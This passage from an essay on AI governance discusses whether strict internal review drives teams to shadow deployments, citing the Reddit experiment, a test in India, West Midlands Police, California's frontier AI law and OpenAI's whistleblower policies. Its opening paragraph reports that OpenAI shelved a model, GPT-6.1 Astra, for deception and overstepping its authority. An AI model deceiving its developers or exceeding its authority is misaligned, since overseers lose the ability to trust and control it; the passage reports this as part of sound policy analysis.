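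GPT-6.1 Astra would be a good case for outsiders to examine. OpenAI shelved the model for deception and overstepping its authority more than three weeks after announcing the internal evaluation. If staff had been using the model, the internal standard was probably lower than the release standard, or the internal evaluation had missed the problem. If they had not, the evaluation may have kept a flawed model out of everyday work. The assessors now embedded at OpenAI could find out whether staff had used it.

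California's law on frontier AI may give such rules more force, since it penalises developers that break the safety rules they publish. A company therefore takes on more risk by skipping an internal evaluation if it included that evaluation in its official safety framework than if it only mentioned it in a launch announcement. This could encourage clear commitments, but it could also lead lawyers to keep the framework vague.

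### Does strict review cause avoidance?

The Reddit experiment and the India test offer little support for the simplest version of critics' argument that strict review drives teams away, which is that people avoid review because it is slow. The Zurich committee had given its opinion months before the Reddit experiment started. The researchers' difficulty was with the advice, which they could follow only by abandoning the secrecy that their design required. A faster review would not have changed the advice, though making it binding might have stopped them.

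The committee was not strict either, because the researchers could legally ignore it. West Midlands Police also had an advisory committee, but staff there reportedly left finished tools unused while they waited for permission they did not need. One likely reason for the difference is that the researcher who left Zurich had much less to lose than the police, who bring projects to the same committee repeatedly and would make their next meeting harder by ignoring it.

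When a company makes review compulsory, systems that were already running without review start to count as shadow deployments. Suppose a company has 50 AI systems and no review, then introduces a compulsory one, and teams submit 35 of the systems. The other 15 are now shadow deployments, although nothing about them has changed. The rule has made matters worse only if some teams start hiding work that they used to discuss openly. If five of the 15 teams used to ask the security staff for informal advice and stopped because they feared the new form, their systems are probably less safe than before, and the company has to weigh that loss against the gains from reviewing the 35 submitted systems.

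Figures on missing reviews can mislead in the same way. The US Department of Homeland Security had a far larger share of systems without a current privacy impact assessment than the State Department, but it also wrote much longer assessments. The extra work may have caused a backlog, which would be a drawback of strict review. But the State Department's record looks better partly because its assessments required so little work.

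To separate these explanations, an organisation would need to count its systems without relying on the teams that built them. It could compare purchase records and network logs with the list of reviewed projects, then see whether the unreviewed share grows when the queue gets longer. If it does, delay is probably leading teams to skip review. If the share stays the same, the organisation should ask whether teams know about the rule and expect any consequences for breaking it. An amnesty would help answer both questions, because teams could register their systems without punishment and explain why they had not done so before.

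Outsiders learn about skipped reviews mostly from people who come forward. The Reddit experiment became public because the researchers told the moderators about it, and a former employee helped to expose the test in India. According to Warren and Trahan, until May 2024 people leaving OpenAI risked losing their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI has since dropped those terms, and in March 2024 it opened an anonymous line for staff to report concerns. If more cases come to light after these changes, it could be because staff feel safer reporting them, not because more teams are avoiding review.
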